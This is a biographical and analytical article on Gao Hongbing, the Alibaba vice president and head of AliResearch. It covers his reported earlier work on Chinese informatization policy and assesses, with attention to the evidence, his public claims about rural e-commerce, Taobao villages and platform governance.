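# Gao Hongbing (高红冰): from Chinese informatization policy to the Alibaba Research Institute

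## Education and work on Chinese internet policy

Gao Hongbing (高红冰) is a Chinese internet policy specialist who became a vice president of Alibaba Group and head of AliResearch, its research institute for policy and the digital economy. Earlier in his career, he helped draft internet rules and plans to spread information technology in China. By 2017 he was representing Alibaba at international meetings. That April, UNCTAD, the UN trade and development body, listed him on an e-commerce panel with the chief economist of the International Trade Centre and a Chinese furniture maker who led the e-commerce association of Shaji.

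Gao's career is of interest because he helped write internet policy and later spoke for a company subject to it. Someone with that background brings an employer at least a working knowledge of how officials frame a problem and whose agreement a draft needs. Whether Gao brought Alibaba more than that depends on which rules he worked on, for which office, and how long before he joined the company.

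Details of Gao's earlier policy work are scarce. The fullest account found is *Gao Hongbing*, an undated speaker note of a few lines on an event website of the United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO). According to the note, he has extensive experience in drafting "informatization development strategies, internet regulations and policies", and sat on the policy and strategy councils of several large technology companies before he joined Alibaba. Conference organisers usually print what a speaker or the speaker's employer sends them, so this is probably Gao's own description of his career, or Alibaba's. It may be accurate, but no government document has been found to confirm it.

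### Informatization and the bodies that ran it

Informatization (信息化) is the Chinese state's term for spreading information technology through the economy, government and society. Ning Jiajun (宁家骏), a member of the state's expert advisory committee on informatization, took the official definition from the 2006 national strategy in his 2013 lecture slides, *以国家信息化战略引领新时期信息化建设的刍议*. The strategy defines informatization as a historical process in which society makes full use of information technology, develops its information resources and shares knowledge, thereby raising the quality of growth and changing the structure of the economy. This definition covers customs databases and hospital patient records as well as rural broadband lines. One of the projects on Ning's slides was a tax system whose third phase was supposed to raise the share of tax actually collected from 63.5% in 2002 to about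 75%.

So a person who drafted "informatization strategies" may have spent years on matters that had little to do with websites or online shops.

Historians disagree about when Chinese internet policy began. Ning starts in 1956. Zheng Zhenyu (郑振宇), in *改革开放以来我国互联网治理的演变历程与基本经验*, an article marking forty years of China's economic reforms, traces internet governance to the state informatization work of the late 1970s. In *Historicizing Internet Regulation in China* (2021), Miao, Jiang and Pang, scholars of Chinese media and policy, point to the influence of foreign ideas about a "Third Wave" and an information superhighway, under which "informatization" came to stand for modernization and progress. The government institutions are easier to date. Zheng ends the preparatory stage in 1993, and the first milestone on Ning's list is from December of that year.

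*The Internet Timeline of China 1986~2003* (2012), a chronology by CNNIC, the organisation that administers China's national domain names, records the government's work on informatization in 1993. In March, Vice Premier Zhu Rongji proposed the Golden Bridge Project, a national network for economic information. In August, Premier Li Peng released 3 million US dollars from the premier's reserve to begin it. On 10 December, the State Council, China's cabinet, approved a joint conference on the informatization of the economy, chaired by Vice Premier Zou Jiahua. Such a conference brings ministries together, but they keep all their powers. In June 1994, the State Council's general office sent every ministry and province a notice on three "golden" projects: Golden Bridge, Golden Gateway for customs and trade, and Golden Card for electronic payment.

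By then, China had been fully connected to the internet for less than two months. The connection opened on 20 April 1994, over a single 64-kilobit-per-second line that served academic networks. China's informatization policy is therefore older than its public internet, and the people who worked on it had been part of a programme of state computer networks before they worked on internet rules.

On 13 January 1996 the State Council gave the work more authority by setting up a leading group for informatization, again under Zou. The office of the joint conference became the office of the leading group. Chinese government routinely uses leading groups, in which senior officials from several ministries settle disputes that no single ministry can settle, and a small permanent office prepares the papers. Less than three weeks later the State Council issued Decree No. 195, its interim regulations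 on connecting Chinese computer networks to foreign ones.

In July 1996 the office sent experts from several departments to examine the country's four main networks and about 30 internet service providers. A national conference in Shenzhen then adopted a five-year plan for informatization and included the internet in the plan for national infrastructure. (CNNIC dates the conference to 18–21 April 1997, Ning to March.) In May 1997 the office issued provisional rules for domain names and authorised the Chinese Academy of Sciences to found CNNIC. In March 1998 it issued the detailed rules for carrying out the 1996 regulations. At the end of October 1997 China had only 620,000 internet users, 299,000 connected computers and about 1,500 websites.

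Ministries were also writing their own rules at the same time. The Ministry of Posts and Telecommunications issued measures for its network, CHINANET, in April 1996. In June the Ministry of Electronics Industry did the same for the Golden Bridge network, which it handed to a company called Jitong to run. Both ministries had a direct interest in the networks they were regulating. The Ministry of Public Security followed in December 1997 with rules on network security.

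In March 1998 the National People's Congress, China's legislature, approved a new Ministry of Information Industry. It took charge of electronics manufacturing, communications and software, and was to promote informatization in the economy and social services. Miao and colleagues describe it as the prominent internet regulator of the period, when officials thought of the internet mainly as a matter of industry and technology. The older office was still active in July 1998, when CNNIC records it accepting a new centre for testing internet security products.

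Having one ministry did not end the rivalry between agencies. Miao and colleagues collected 358 national policy documents on the internet from 1994 to 2017 and found 71 agencies involved in regulating it. They repeat a Chinese joke about the result, "nine dragons bringing no rain". Only four of the documents were laws passed by the National People's Congress. The rest were regulations, decisions, measures, opinions and notices, many of which an agency could issue by itself. They cite an earlier scholar's view that agencies wrote such texts to enlarge their own powers. Government computing was also fragmented. Ning cites an official survey that found 80 separate networks across 38 ministries and commissions, and puts the use of network capacity below 5%.

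Informatization also remained a top priority in national planning. In October 2000 the Communist Party's Central Committee resolved to use it to drive industrialization. Two years later a national leading group made electronic government the priority. In March 2006 the general offices of the Central Committee and the State Council jointly sent a long-range plan to provinces, ministries and the headquarters of the armed forces. The plan appears in English as DigiChina's *2006-2020 National Informatization Development Strategy* (2006).

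### What is known of Gao's part

Gao's role in this history is uncertain. UNIDO names no ministry, office, job title, year, strategy or regulation, and no other source found so far connects him with a particular text. Presenting any of the measures above as an example of his work would be guesswork.

The title of the 2006 strategy contains the phrase "informatization development strategy", and UNIDO's note uses the same phrase in the plural. The phrase is common in Chinese policy language, and a ministry, a province or a state company could each have a strategy of that name. The match is a reason to check whether Gao helped draft the 2006 strategy, but it is not evidence that he did.

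It is unclear whether he did this drafting as an official. "Experience in drafting" could describe either a civil servant in the leading group's office or the Ministry of Information Industry, or an outside expert whom such a body called in. Both arrangements existed. The office used experts from other departments for its 1996 inspection, and Ning held seats on several state expert committees. The distinction matters for judging his later move to Alibaba, because a civil servant who prepares binding rules and then joins a company subject to them raises far more questions about loyalty and inside knowledge than an adviser whose suggestions the ministry was free to ignore.

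UNIDO's wording leaves open whether Gao did most of his drafting in the 1990s or was still drafting ten years later. The timing matters because, as Miao and colleagues found, the emphasis of Chinese internet policy moved from infrastructure to online content and then to the digital economy. If Gao drafted mostly in the 1990s, he probably worked on who could run a network, how it connected abroad and who registered domain names. Those rules were not written with Alibaba in mind, since the company dates only from around 2000. If he was still drafting ten years later, the rules could have directly affected online trade.

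Gao's absence from the official record is weak evidence that he did not work on internet regulations. Chinese regulations carry the name of the body that issues them, not the names of the people who draft them. Similarly, CNNIC's chronology for 1993 to 1998 names premiers, vice premiers and some network scientists, but none of the people who wrote the rules. Staff lists, meeting records or colleagues' memoirs would be better places to look for him.

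No source has been found for his university, subject or degree. A UNIDO note calls him a professor at two schools that train officials, but practitioners can hold such posts, so they don't show where he studied. The same note lists him as a council member of a "Center for Informatization Study" without naming the institution behind it. This shows that he, or whoever wrote the note, still considered informatization his field after he had joined Alibaba.

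### Gao Hongbing and Gao Hongbin

Searching English-language sources to fill these gaps may turn up the long and well-documented government career of a different man, Gao Hongbin (高鸿宾), a Beijing-born official who worked on rural poverty and died in May 2024. He studied agricultural policy from the early 1980s and then held posts in the State Council's office for the economic development of poor areas. From 1994 he was deputy director and later director of the office of the State Council's leading group for poverty alleviation. In 1995 he also took charge of that group's centre for foreign-funded projects.

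In Latin letters the two names differ only by a final "g", and many Mandarin speakers pronounce the two endings almost the same. The two men's careers are also similar enough to confuse readers. One Gao worked in the office of a State Council leading group in the 1990s, where a reader might expect to find the other. The poverty official dealt with the rural economy, and the Alibaba executive later spoke about rural e-commerce. *Beijing Review*, a state-run English-language magazine, printed the Alibaba executive's name as "Gao Hongbin".

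Other outlets spelled the name correctly. *Hot topics under discussion at the 2017 Summer Davos* (Yang, 2017), a *China Daily* report from the World Economic Forum's summer meeting in Dalian, gives "Gao Hongbing" with both his Alibaba titles, and UNCTAD uses the Western order, "Hongbing Gao". The Chinese characters are the safest way to tell the two people apart, since the Alibaba executive's given name is 红冰 and the poverty official's is 鸿宾. Where a source gives only the Latin spelling, readers have to rely on the employer. A mention of a "Gao Hongbin" at a State Council office in the 1990s is not evidence about the Alibaba executive.

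### Company councils before Alibaba

UNIDO's note is again the only source for the years just before Alibaba. It lists Gao as a member of the "policy and strategic council" of many companies, including the telecommunications equipment maker Huawei, the messaging and games company Tencent, and the search company Baidu. The note gives no dates, and no second source has been found for any of these three seats.

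Tencent and Baidu, like Alibaba, were founded around 2000, so Gao cannot have advised either of them much before then. Huawei is older, so his advisory role there could go back further. He held all three roles before joining Alibaba, but it is unclear from the note whether they also came after his drafting work. He may have left policy work and then advised companies, or he may have done both at once. Doing both at once would be unremarkable for an independent expert but awkward for a serving official, so it matters which he was.

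A policy and strategy council sounds like a panel of outside advisers that meets occasionally to tell a company where regulation is heading. Membership does not make someone a director or an employee, so Gao could have sat on several councils at the same time, even though the companies had competing interests. If the note is accurate, he was most likely a policy specialist whom several large firms consulted, not an executive rising inside one of them. No evidence has come to light that he founded, managed or worked full time for a company in those years.

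Gao's work advising several firms also makes his move from government to industry look more gradual. By the time he joined Alibaba, he would already have been explaining government policy to internet companies for some time, and Alibaba's competitors would have known him too.

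## Alibaba vice president and head of AliResearch

Gao presented *Inclusive Growth and E-commerce* (2017) at UNCTAD's e-commerce week in Geneva on 24 April 2017. Its title slide lists him as "Vice President of Alibaba Group & Director of AliResearch", the earliest dated use of either title found so far. No announcement of his appointment has been found, so the year he joined Alibaba and his first job there are unknown. AliResearch was already ten years old in April 2017, so Gao had at least one predecessor unless he had led it from the start, but no source found names one.

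Sources continued to use these titles over the next three years. In December 2017, a speaker in the World Bank's *From local to global* (2017) greeted him as "Vice President GAO Hongbing". Coresight Research (2019), a retail research firm, gave both titles in January 2019, as did Ma (2019) in the *Beijing Review* article *Business That Clicks*. On 9 January 2020, Chen (2020) described him as head of AliResearch in the *China Daily* report *Alibaba*.

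UNIDO gives Gao's title as "President of AliResearch", while most other sources use "Director". The difference probably comes from translation rather than a promotion. The head of a Chinese research institute (研究院) normally has the title 院长, which translators render as director, president or dean. AliResearch had a 副院长, or deputy 院长, around the end of 2020, which implies that it also had a 院长. No source found gives Gao himself that title, so this remains an inference.

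Presumably, "vice president" was Gao's rank in the group and running the institute was his job. Baidu used the title similarly. For example, one of its vice presidents was also its editor-in-chief.

### An institute inside the company

AliResearch says it was founded in April 2007. It describes itself as a think tank rooted in Alibaba's commercial "ecosystem" of online shopping, delivery, cloud computing and data, and it promises to share data, cases and ideas with outside researchers. Its listed research subjects include new business models and forms of organisation, delivery and rural e-commerce, and the effect of the internet on jobs, consumption and trade. It also lists internet governance, which it takes to include both the rules of online markets and e-commerce legislation. This is the subject closest to Gao's earlier policy work.

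The institute has several research centres, including one for digital business and one for strategic research. Aileen Wang was deputy director of the strategic research centre and worked on cooperation with international organisations and research institutions, according to the World Economic Forum's *Aileen Wang*. Wang had previously analysed Chinese fiscal and monetary policy for investors at Thomson Reuters. By September 2025, the institute also had centres for AI governance and the data economy, both led by Fu Hongyu, according to the University of Hong Kong's *Fu Hongyu*.

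Some of the staff came from academia. Meng Ye, a former senior expert at AliResearch, had been an associate professor at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, the state's main institution for social research, according to a World Economic Forum profile. Meng later ran another research institute in Alibaba's media and entertainment business. Fu was head researcher of Alibaba's science and technology ethics committee alongside his work at the two centres. People could evidently move between AliResearch and the rest of the company, or work for both at once. No separate board, budget or charter has come to light, so it is safest to treat AliResearch as a department of Alibaba that publishes research.

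The institute's events show that it wanted to reach both government officials and businesses. At the December 2017 summit on Taobao villages (AliResearch's label for villages with large online sales and many active online shops), the World Bank speaker greeted a vice governor, a Party secretary and a mayor before Gao. A research official from the State Council spoke at the summit that Coresight Research covered in January 2019. Hu (2020), in *2020 Observing China Forum*, reported that the November 2020 forum in Shanghai covered topics more relevant to retailers than to mayors: Alibaba's annual shopping festival, which had just grown from one day to eleven, and the effect of the pandemic on digitalization. The Peking University BiMBA's *Prof. Huang Yiping* (2023), an account of AliResearch's "New Economy Think Tank Summit", focuses on the economist Huang's argument that growth through innovation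 depends on an open attitude.

Officials are the most important part of this mixed audience for Alibaba because they decide on the roads, broadband and tax treatment that online sellers depend on, and they also write the rules for Alibaba itself.

### One joint report, from data to publication

Around the end of 2020, AliResearch published a report with the consultancy Bain & Company and Baidu's development research centre. The report is undated, but it covers EU proposals of December 2020 and treats China's next five-year plan as still to come. *中国数字经济互联网之中国特色发展模式* argues that leading companies in China went digital quickly because they used a distinctively Chinese kind of platform. A platform here is a company whose online service brings together other parties, such as buyers and sellers, and sets the rules for their dealings. The two main examples are Alibaba and Baidu, so two of the report's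 three publishers were writing about their own companies.

Zhang Qingchun, who headed AliResearch's digital business centre, writes in a foreword that the team studied firms with outstanding results, hoping to find their "growth code" (增长密码). Alibaba and Baidu supplied examples from their own case libraries. Bain contributed its consulting experience, market research, industry interviews, and analysis of financial information from unnamed sources. Twelve companies, including Starbucks, L'Oréal and Unilever, helped write the cases.

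L'Oréal combined its own customer and operating data with Alibaba's records of what shoppers browsed, bought, paid for and commented on. It added comments about its brands, which it collected every day from more than 30,000 websites. It then sorted consumers into eight groups and tailored its marketing to each. The click-through rate on its advertisements was 50–100% above the market average, and the share of people who went on to buy rose about threefold. Bain and its partners credit these results to L'Oréal's use of Alibaba's data.

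They may be right, but the case doesn't show it, because L'Oréal used three sources of data and only one was Alibaba's. The report doesn't compare these campaigns with similar L'Oréal campaigns that didn't use Alibaba's records, so Alibaba's contribution can't be isolated.

Alibaba's effect on Starbucks's online sales is also hard to isolate. Online orders made up 26% of Starbucks's sales in China in the quarter to September 2020, which Bain and its partners attributed to Alibaba's help with everything from attracting customers to delivery. But Bain's research had found that the pandemic was pushing shoppers online that year, so some of those orders would probably have been placed without Alibaba's help.

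The choice of cases is a bigger problem than either of these. The study covers only high performers, such as Bestore, a snack company that worked with Alibaba and halved its supply chain's response time. It would have excluded a snack company that paid for the same services and gained nothing, so readers can't tell how often the approach succeeds.

The team used the cases to derive four features of the Chinese platform model, four causes of its spread and some advice to businesses. It drew on outside figures for the causes, such as market shares from Euromonitor and patent counts from a state research centre, which anyone can look up. The twelve entries in the reference list are all of this general kind, and none deals with the results of a company in the case studies. The figures that an outsider can check are therefore mostly about the Chinese economy, and the only sources for the figures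 on what Alibaba did for its customers are Alibaba and those customers.

Bain states at the front of the report that it did not independently verify the financial information it obtained and cannot guarantee that the information is accurate or complete. Consultancies routinely print such disclaimers, so this one isn't a sign that anything is wrong, but the report doesn't mention anyone else checking the figures either. Bain employed seven of the nine named authors, so Alibaba did not write most of the text. But the steering committee had one member from each organisation, and AliResearch's was its deputy head, An Xiaopeng (安筱鹏).

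The advice at the end is that firms with limited resources should rely on outside platforms for customer traffic, technology and digital infrastructure. This suits Alibaba, which sells all three. One of the model companies, the skincare brand Lin Qingxuan, had moved all its systems to Alibaba's cloud.

The report is more than advertising. China's market regulator had published draft antitrust guidelines for platforms in November 2020, and two Bain partners write in their foreword that nobody should ignore the risks of platforms and that antitrust policy would help contain them. The report's summary also urges companies and platforms to accept supervision willingly. But the report treats the risks abstractly, since none of its cases is about a merchant who lost out by depending on a platform.

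### Data nobody else has

The best argument for an institute like AliResearch is that only Alibaba has its transaction records. They can show where sellers are, what they sell and how fast their sales grow, including in places that official surveys may take years to reach. AliResearch could identify three Taobao villages in 2009 and 4,310 in 2019 because its owner ran the marketplace. An outside researcher would have had to go from village to village asking shopkeepers about their sales. Without a research institute, most of this information would probably never leave Alibaba in any form.

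At the 2016 Taobao village summit, the World Bank signed an agreement with Alibaba Group for joint research on e-commerce development in China. Ma reports that Nanjing University, Zhejiang University and the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences co-authored the 2019 report on Taobao villages.

However, Alibaba gains when AliResearch finds that online selling makes villages richer or companies faster. Alibaba chooses which questions to study with its records and can withhold unwelcome answers, which is a greater danger than someone inventing a number. In the Bain report, for example, an auditor could have confirmed every figure, but the claim that platforms caused the companies' success would still have lacked support because of which companies the team picked and which comparisons it left out.

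Outside partners reduce this danger only if they can examine the underlying records and publish what they find, including results the company dislikes. It is unclear whether the universities had that freedom in 2019. They were also co-authors, so they shared credit for the findings and were poorly placed to judge them.

The World Bank was not a disinterested observer either, though it looks like a stronger check because it has its own economists and no stake in Alibaba's sales. Two years after the agreement, its then president, Jim Yong Kim, told a trade fair in China that e-commerce had played a big part in reducing poverty and had set an example for rural areas around the world. He had just toured Guizhou, a province where farmers were selling kiwi fruit online. The bank's blog also has an author page for Ruidong Zhang, an Alibaba specialist, which lists among his works a 2015 study called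 *E-commerce Enables Weak Birds to Fly High*.

Readers can reasonably treat AliResearch's figures as company data. They are probably good evidence of how much people sold on Alibaba's marketplaces and where the sellers were. They are much weaker evidence that Alibaba caused a village or a firm to prosper, because sales records alone don't show what would have happened without Alibaba.

It is also hard to say how much of this work was Gao's. As head of the institute, he was presumably responsible for what it published, but he may not have written it. The Bain report, for example, credits An Xiaopeng and Zhang Qingchun and does not list Gao as an author or a member of its steering committee. AliResearch's findings are therefore best attributed to the institute, except where Gao signed a text or argued a point in public.

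### Teaching and council seats

Gao also held three roles outside Alibaba, according to the UNIDO speaker note. He sat on the council of the Center for Informatization Study and was a professor at the China Executive Leadership Academy in Pudong, Shanghai, and at the Zhejiang Provincial Party School. The note gives no dates for these roles but lists them alongside his Alibaba titles, so he held them while running AliResearch.

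The best clue to the note's date is a "GC Programme" on the same website. It is probably the programme of UNIDO's General Conference, which meets in odd-numbered years. The note could therefore date from 2017 or 2019, when, according to other sources, Gao was at AliResearch, though a later year is also possible.

Alibaba has its headquarters in Zhejiang, so a professor at the provincial Party school would have had local officials as students, some of whom presumably dealt with the company. That gave Gao a chance to explain Alibaba's business to them and to hear what worried them about it. How much he taught is unclear, because a "professor" at such a school may teach a regular course or give an occasional guest lecture.

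No record has been found of Gao serving on a government expert committee. Others at AliResearch did similar work, which could be mistakenly credited to him as head of the institute. Fu Hongyu, for example, co-wrote an expert draft of a Chinese law on artificial intelligence and led major projects for the National Social Science Fund, which provides state research funding.

### After January 2020

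Chen's report of 9 January 2020 is the latest dated evidence of Gao in the post, though he could have run AliResearch for years afterwards. No source found up to December 2026 records his departure, a successor or a new job.

AliResearch held its Shanghai forum in November 2020, finished the report with Bain and Baidu around the end of that year, organised the think tank summit in early 2023 and was still active in September 2025. The accounts of these later activities do not mention Gao, but that is weak evidence that he had left. A deputy could easily have sat on the Bain steering committee while Gao was still in charge, and the Hong Kong note is about Fu, so there was no reason for it to mention his boss.

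Qian (2023), in *[Exclusive] Alibaba Think Tank Head Quits Internet Giant, Source Says*, reported in October 2023 that Chen Long, president of Luohan Academy, had resigned at the end of September. Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, had set up Luohan Academy as a research institute separate from AliResearch. Because the headline doesn't name Chen or his institute, the story could easily be mistaken for a report of Gao's departure.

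## Public arguments on rural e-commerce, platforms and AI

Gao's Geneva talk of April 2017 is the fullest public statement of his views found so far. AliResearch organised the session with UNCTAD and the International Trade Centre and released its own report there, according to UNCTAD's *Inclusive Development and E-Commerce* (2017). So Gao was making Alibaba's case at an event Alibaba had helped to arrange. The next day, Jack Ma said at the same UN gathering that e-commerce was "designed for developing countries", according to *Ma At UN*, a report on Alibaba's news site, Alizila.

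### The argument in Geneva

Gao opened by saying that world economic growth had fallen to 3.1% in 2016, from 4–5% before the financial crisis, and that 30% of rural people lived in extreme poverty. He then argued that China's experience showed e-commerce could drive "inclusive growth", meaning growth that reaches poor and marginal groups.

Gao argues that a small seller working alone can't compete with a large company. In his view, a platform lets that seller compete for the same customers by providing technology, data, trading rules and connections to suppliers.

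One of his examples was credit from MYbank, an online bank affiliated with Alibaba. Applications took three minutes, and the bank approved loans in one second without any human involvement. It had lent more than 700 billion yuan to over 4 million small businesses. Borrowers had received roughly 175,000 yuan each on average, but the average outstanding balance was below 30,000 yuan, so they were evidently taking out small loans repeatedly. A bank that paid staff to assess each of these loans would struggle to make money on them.

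Gao also reported that women owned 49.4% of the active shops on Alibaba's retail platforms and made 46.7% of the sales. On average, a woman's shop therefore sold only about 10% less than a man's. He also reported that more than 316,000 disabled sellers sold over 10 billion yuan of goods in 2015. These figures are good evidence that the marketplaces were open to people who often have trouble finding work or starting a business.

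The employment figure is weaker because 19.07 million of the 30.83 million jobs Gao credited to Alibaba's retail business were indirect, and the total does not subtract jobs lost in shops whose customers moved online. Two years later, the World Bank and Alibaba Group (2019) acknowledged in a joint study that there was still little research on how much e-commerce adds to traditional business and how much it replaces it.

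Gao wanted governments and international organisations to extend internet access and encourage private investment in payments, delivery and credit. He also wanted them to favour small firms through tax, financial and price policies, train people in digital skills, and work with companies to "incubate new rules" for the digital economy.

He presented the Electronic World Trade Platform (eWTP) as a way to do this across borders. The eWTP is Alibaba's proposal for rules and services that help small firms trade internationally online. G20 leaders had mentioned it in their Hangzhou communiqué in September 2016, and Malaysia had launched the first eWTP hub outside China a month before Gao spoke. The mention did not commit any government to act, and the hub was too new to have results.

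Kibyoung Kim, a panel member and official at South Korea's interior ministry, questioned whether other countries could copy Alibaba's model, according to Digital Watch's *Inclusive development and e-commerce* (2017). South Korea had built its own online network for farming and fishing villages, and Kim thought each country had to find its own approach.

### Suining

Gao's main example was Suining, a county in Jiangsu province on China's east coast. Its yearly online sales rose from 300 million yuan in 2010 to 13.6 billion in 2016, or about 89% a year. By then the county had 36,900 online shops and 83 delivery companies, and Gao said e-commerce had created 200,000 jobs. Local workshops had replaced simple equipment with computer-controlled machine tools.

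The boom began in Shaji, a town in Suining. One of its villages had moved from pig farming in the 1980s to recycling plastic waste in the 1990s, according to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2016*. In 2006 a migrant came home and opened an online shop, and others followed.

Some of this growth reflected a national trend. Online retail sales across China grew by 53% a year between 2008 and 2018, according to the World Bank and Alibaba study. If Suining's sales had grown at that rate from 2010, they would have reached about 3.8 billion yuan in 2016. They were more than three times that, so something about the place, its products or its people must also have mattered.

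The figure of 200,000 jobs is harder to accept as it stands. That is 5.4 jobs per shop, but the same study found that nearly two-thirds of shop owners in Taobao villages had no employees. Most of the jobs must therefore have been in workshops, packing and delivery, and many may have been part-time. Sales were only 68,000 yuan per job, which had to cover materials, transport and advertising as well as wages. Gao doesn't explain in his slides how AliResearch counted jobs.

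Still, Suining is good evidence for the claim as Gao worded it. He asked whether e-commerce was *able* to drive inclusive growth, and one county where it did is enough to show that it was. His requests to governments need stronger support, because a minister deciding whether to spend public money on rural e-commerce has to know what would probably happen in an ordinary county.

### Taobao villages and the 80% income gap

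Taobao villages don't provide the evidence to answer that question, because AliResearch labels a village only after it has succeeded. To qualify, a village needs at least 10 million yuan in yearly online sales and either 100 active shops or participation by a tenth of households. The list therefore leaves out failures, as do the case studies in the Bain report.

In Geneva, Gao put the number of Taobao villages at 1,311, and by 2018 there were 3,202. Only 45 of the 3,202 were in counties that the state classed as poverty-stricken, and 18 of those 45 were in a single county. Between 2013 and 2016, a quarter of the poverty-stricken counties made 90% of the group's online sales. The poverty-stricken counties as a whole bought far more than they sold through Alibaba's platforms in 2016, with purchases of 205.2 billion yuan and sales of 29 billion.

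All these later figures come from a study by the World Bank and Alibaba Group. Gao was one of seven people who guided the study, but he was not an author. The team surveyed a representative sample of the 2,118 Taobao villages that existed in 2017. Income per person was 80% higher in households that took part in e-commerce than in neighbouring households that did not.

The 80% figure isn't the gain from going online, because the households that went online were different to begin with. Luo and Niu (2019), in *E-Commerce Participation and Household Income Growth in Taobao Villages*, a background paper to the study, found that they tended to have younger heads, more technical or vocational schooling and experience of working in cities. Such people would probably have earned more than their neighbours anyway. Luo and Niu also found some signs that participation itself raised incomes strongly,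 so the true effect may still be large.

The joint study states that it makes no causal claims. It also has no data on villages outside the Taobao list, so it can't show whether a Taobao village did better than a similar village without online shops. It reports that even in the successful places, most shops sold much the same goods as their competitors and few survived their earliest years. Shop owners named the cost of online advertising as one of their main obstacles. Alibaba runs the marketplace, so that money presumably goes to Alibaba.

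### A randomised test of Rural Taobao

Rural Taobao, a separate effort, took e-commerce to villages whether or not they already sold anything online. Alibaba planned to spend 10 billion yuan over three to five years on service centres in 1,000 counties and stations in 100,000 villages. By December 2016, according to Gao, the programme had reached about 500 counties and 28,000 villages.

The best evidence on its effects is an experiment by Couture, Faber and two other economists, reported in *Connecting the Countryside via E-Commerce* (2018). The paper doesn't name the company that ran the programme, and its identity is confidential according to the American Economic Association's *Connecting buyers and sellers in the countryside* (2021). But the World Bank and Alibaba study cites the paper for a figure on purchases through Rural Taobao, so the company was almost certainly Alibaba. The company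 built warehouses near county towns, paid for delivery to and from the villages, and installed a terminal in each village with a manager to help people buy and sell.

The economists worked in eight counties in Anhui, Henan and Guizhou. In each county, they asked the company to add five suitable villages to those it already planned to enter, then drew lots to decide which would get the programme. The draw assigned 60 villages to the programme and 40 to a comparison group. Because the assignment was random, any later difference between the groups should be due to the programme. The economists surveyed 28 households per village around the end of 2015 and returned a year later to interview the same households and some new ones.

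The company opened terminals in only 38 of the 60 villages drawn for the programme, mostly because some people turned down the job of terminal manager, and in 5 of the 40 comparison villages. A village with a willing manager may differ from one without, so the economists compared all the villages in the groups as originally drawn, whether or not they got a terminal. They then roughly doubled the estimate, because the draw had raised a village's chance of getting the programme by only about 51 percentage points.

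They found no significant effect on villagers' incomes, working hours, online sales or business creation. The benefits went to shoppers. About 15% of households ever used the new service to buy things, and these users tended to be younger and richer than their neighbours. In villages that had lacked commercial parcel delivery, users' retail cost of living fell by about 5%, but the average fall across all households there was less than 1%. Villages that already had parcel delivery showed no increase in buying, so the benefits apparently came from delivery, and the terminal and its manager added little.

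A year is a short time to build a business, and Shaji's online trade took longer to grow. A survey of a few dozen households could also miss the one villager who makes a fortune. The economists therefore examined the company's own records for about 12,000 villages. Shipments out of the villages kept growing, but after more than two years the average village still sent out only about 10 parcels a month, weighing 30 kilograms in total. The economists generously assumed that these goods were worth as much per kilogram as China's exports and that villagers kept the whole price. On those assumptions, an entire village earned about 2,000 yuan a month from the shipments, which raised local income by at most 0.17%. A village needs sales of more than 800,000 yuan a month to qualify as a Taobao village.

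The records cover only parcels sent through the company's own network, so they may miss some sales. But income from those sales would have appeared in the household survey, which showed no sign of it either. The company had also picked its villages as promising places for the programme, so the result is stronger evidence against the idea that access to a platform is enough.

Faber, one of the four, was not surprised. Selling online means running a shop page, handling customer ratings and delivering on time, and villagers don't learn to do that from a terminal in the village square. This supports Gao's request for training, though the experiment did not test whether training would have worked.

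The result fits Gao's account of Rural Taobao better than his larger argument. Although the programme was meant to carry goods both to and from villages, every example he gave of it in Geneva was a purchase. One village had pooled money for an 18-metre dragon boat, another had bought pavilions for its park at about half the usual price, and a woman in the north-east had found a Honda that her local dealer didn't have. His examples of people earning money came from Taobao villages. An audience could easily have concluded that opening a service station would turn a place into another Suining, which the experiment does not support.

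Gao deserves some credit for the study, as the economists thank him and four others for access to the transaction records and help with them. Those records confirmed a finding that was awkward for Alibaba. The company did not hide the study, and Luohan Academy, the research institute that Ma had set up, publicised it in *E-Commerce Connects the Countryside in China* (2020). Alibaba was more selective in the foreword to its joint study with the World Bank. Its head of public affairs, Wen Jia, wrote there that 62% of the products on its platforms were missing from rural stores, which matches a figure in the economists' paper, but left out their finding on incomes.

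Government support may have achieved more than access to a platform did. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Digital Dividends?*, studied a state programme for rural e-commerce that had reached 1,016 counties by 2018. Using data from 2006 to 2022, they compared income changes in counties before and after joining with changes elsewhere over the same period. The programme narrowed the income gap between town and countryside, especially in poorer areas, while Taobao villages tended to make inequality worse. Officials chose the counties rather than assigning them at random, so the study is weaker evidence than the experiment. Even so, it supports Gao's view that governments have a large role and weakens his use of Taobao villages as the model.

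### Platform governance

No public statement by Gao on AI has been found, nor any article or interview by him on platform governance, meaning either a platform's rules for its users or the state's rules for platforms. The closest he came to a view on governance was his request in Geneva that governments write new rules together with companies. He also listed "trading rules" among the things a platform gives small firms, so he evidently thought of Alibaba's rule-making as a service to its sellers.

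The Alibaba Research Institute went further in an undated report with Deloitte, *Three Issues of Platform Economics' Cooperative Governance*, which set out the case for "cooperative governance" as a reference for regulators. That is the institute's position and not necessarily Gao's, though a former drafter of internet rules might be expected to favour something close to it.

There is a good practical case for sharing the work. Alibaba had more than 10 million merchants in 2017, far more than government inspectors could visit. The company could see every sale and complaint, and could take down a fraudulent listing the same day. Officials who wanted to do this alone would still need Alibaba's data.

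A platform has a conflict of interest because it makes money from the market it polices. Zou (2021), an economist at Shanghai University of Finance and Economics, modelled how much effort a platform puts into controlling low-quality sellers and found that it was usually less than would be best for society. The shortfall grew with network effects, which make a platform more valuable to each user as others join, so Zou concluded that the state should regulate more strictly where these effects are strong. They were strong for Alibaba, which had 58% of China's online retail sales in 2018, against 16% for its nearest rival, JD.com. Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *Taobao Villages* (2018) called Alibaba a "quasi-monopoly platform".

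Zou's model is about a platform that is too lenient with bad sellers, whereas Alibaba's antitrust case concerned harsh treatment of good ones. In April 2021 China's market regulator fined the company 18.2 billion yuan, 4% of its 2019 sales in China. The regulator found that since 2015 Alibaba had forbidden merchants to open shops on rival platforms or join their promotions. According to the decision, Alibaba enforced the ban through its platform rules, data and algorithms, rewarding merchants who complied and punishing those who did not.

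Those same tools make a platform useful as a regulator. A platform that can push a counterfeiter down the search results can do the same to an honest merchant who also sells through JD.com, and an outsider would struggle to tell the two cases apart.

According to the regulator, the practice had already begun when Gao told his audience in Geneva that platforms provide a "level playing field". The penalty doesn't directly contradict him, because he was talking about small sellers competing with large ones, and the case was about Alibaba competing with other platforms. There is also no evidence that he had a part in the practice. But a merchant who can't leave for a rival platform has little protection against higher fees or worse terms, and Gao's argument doesn't address that risk.

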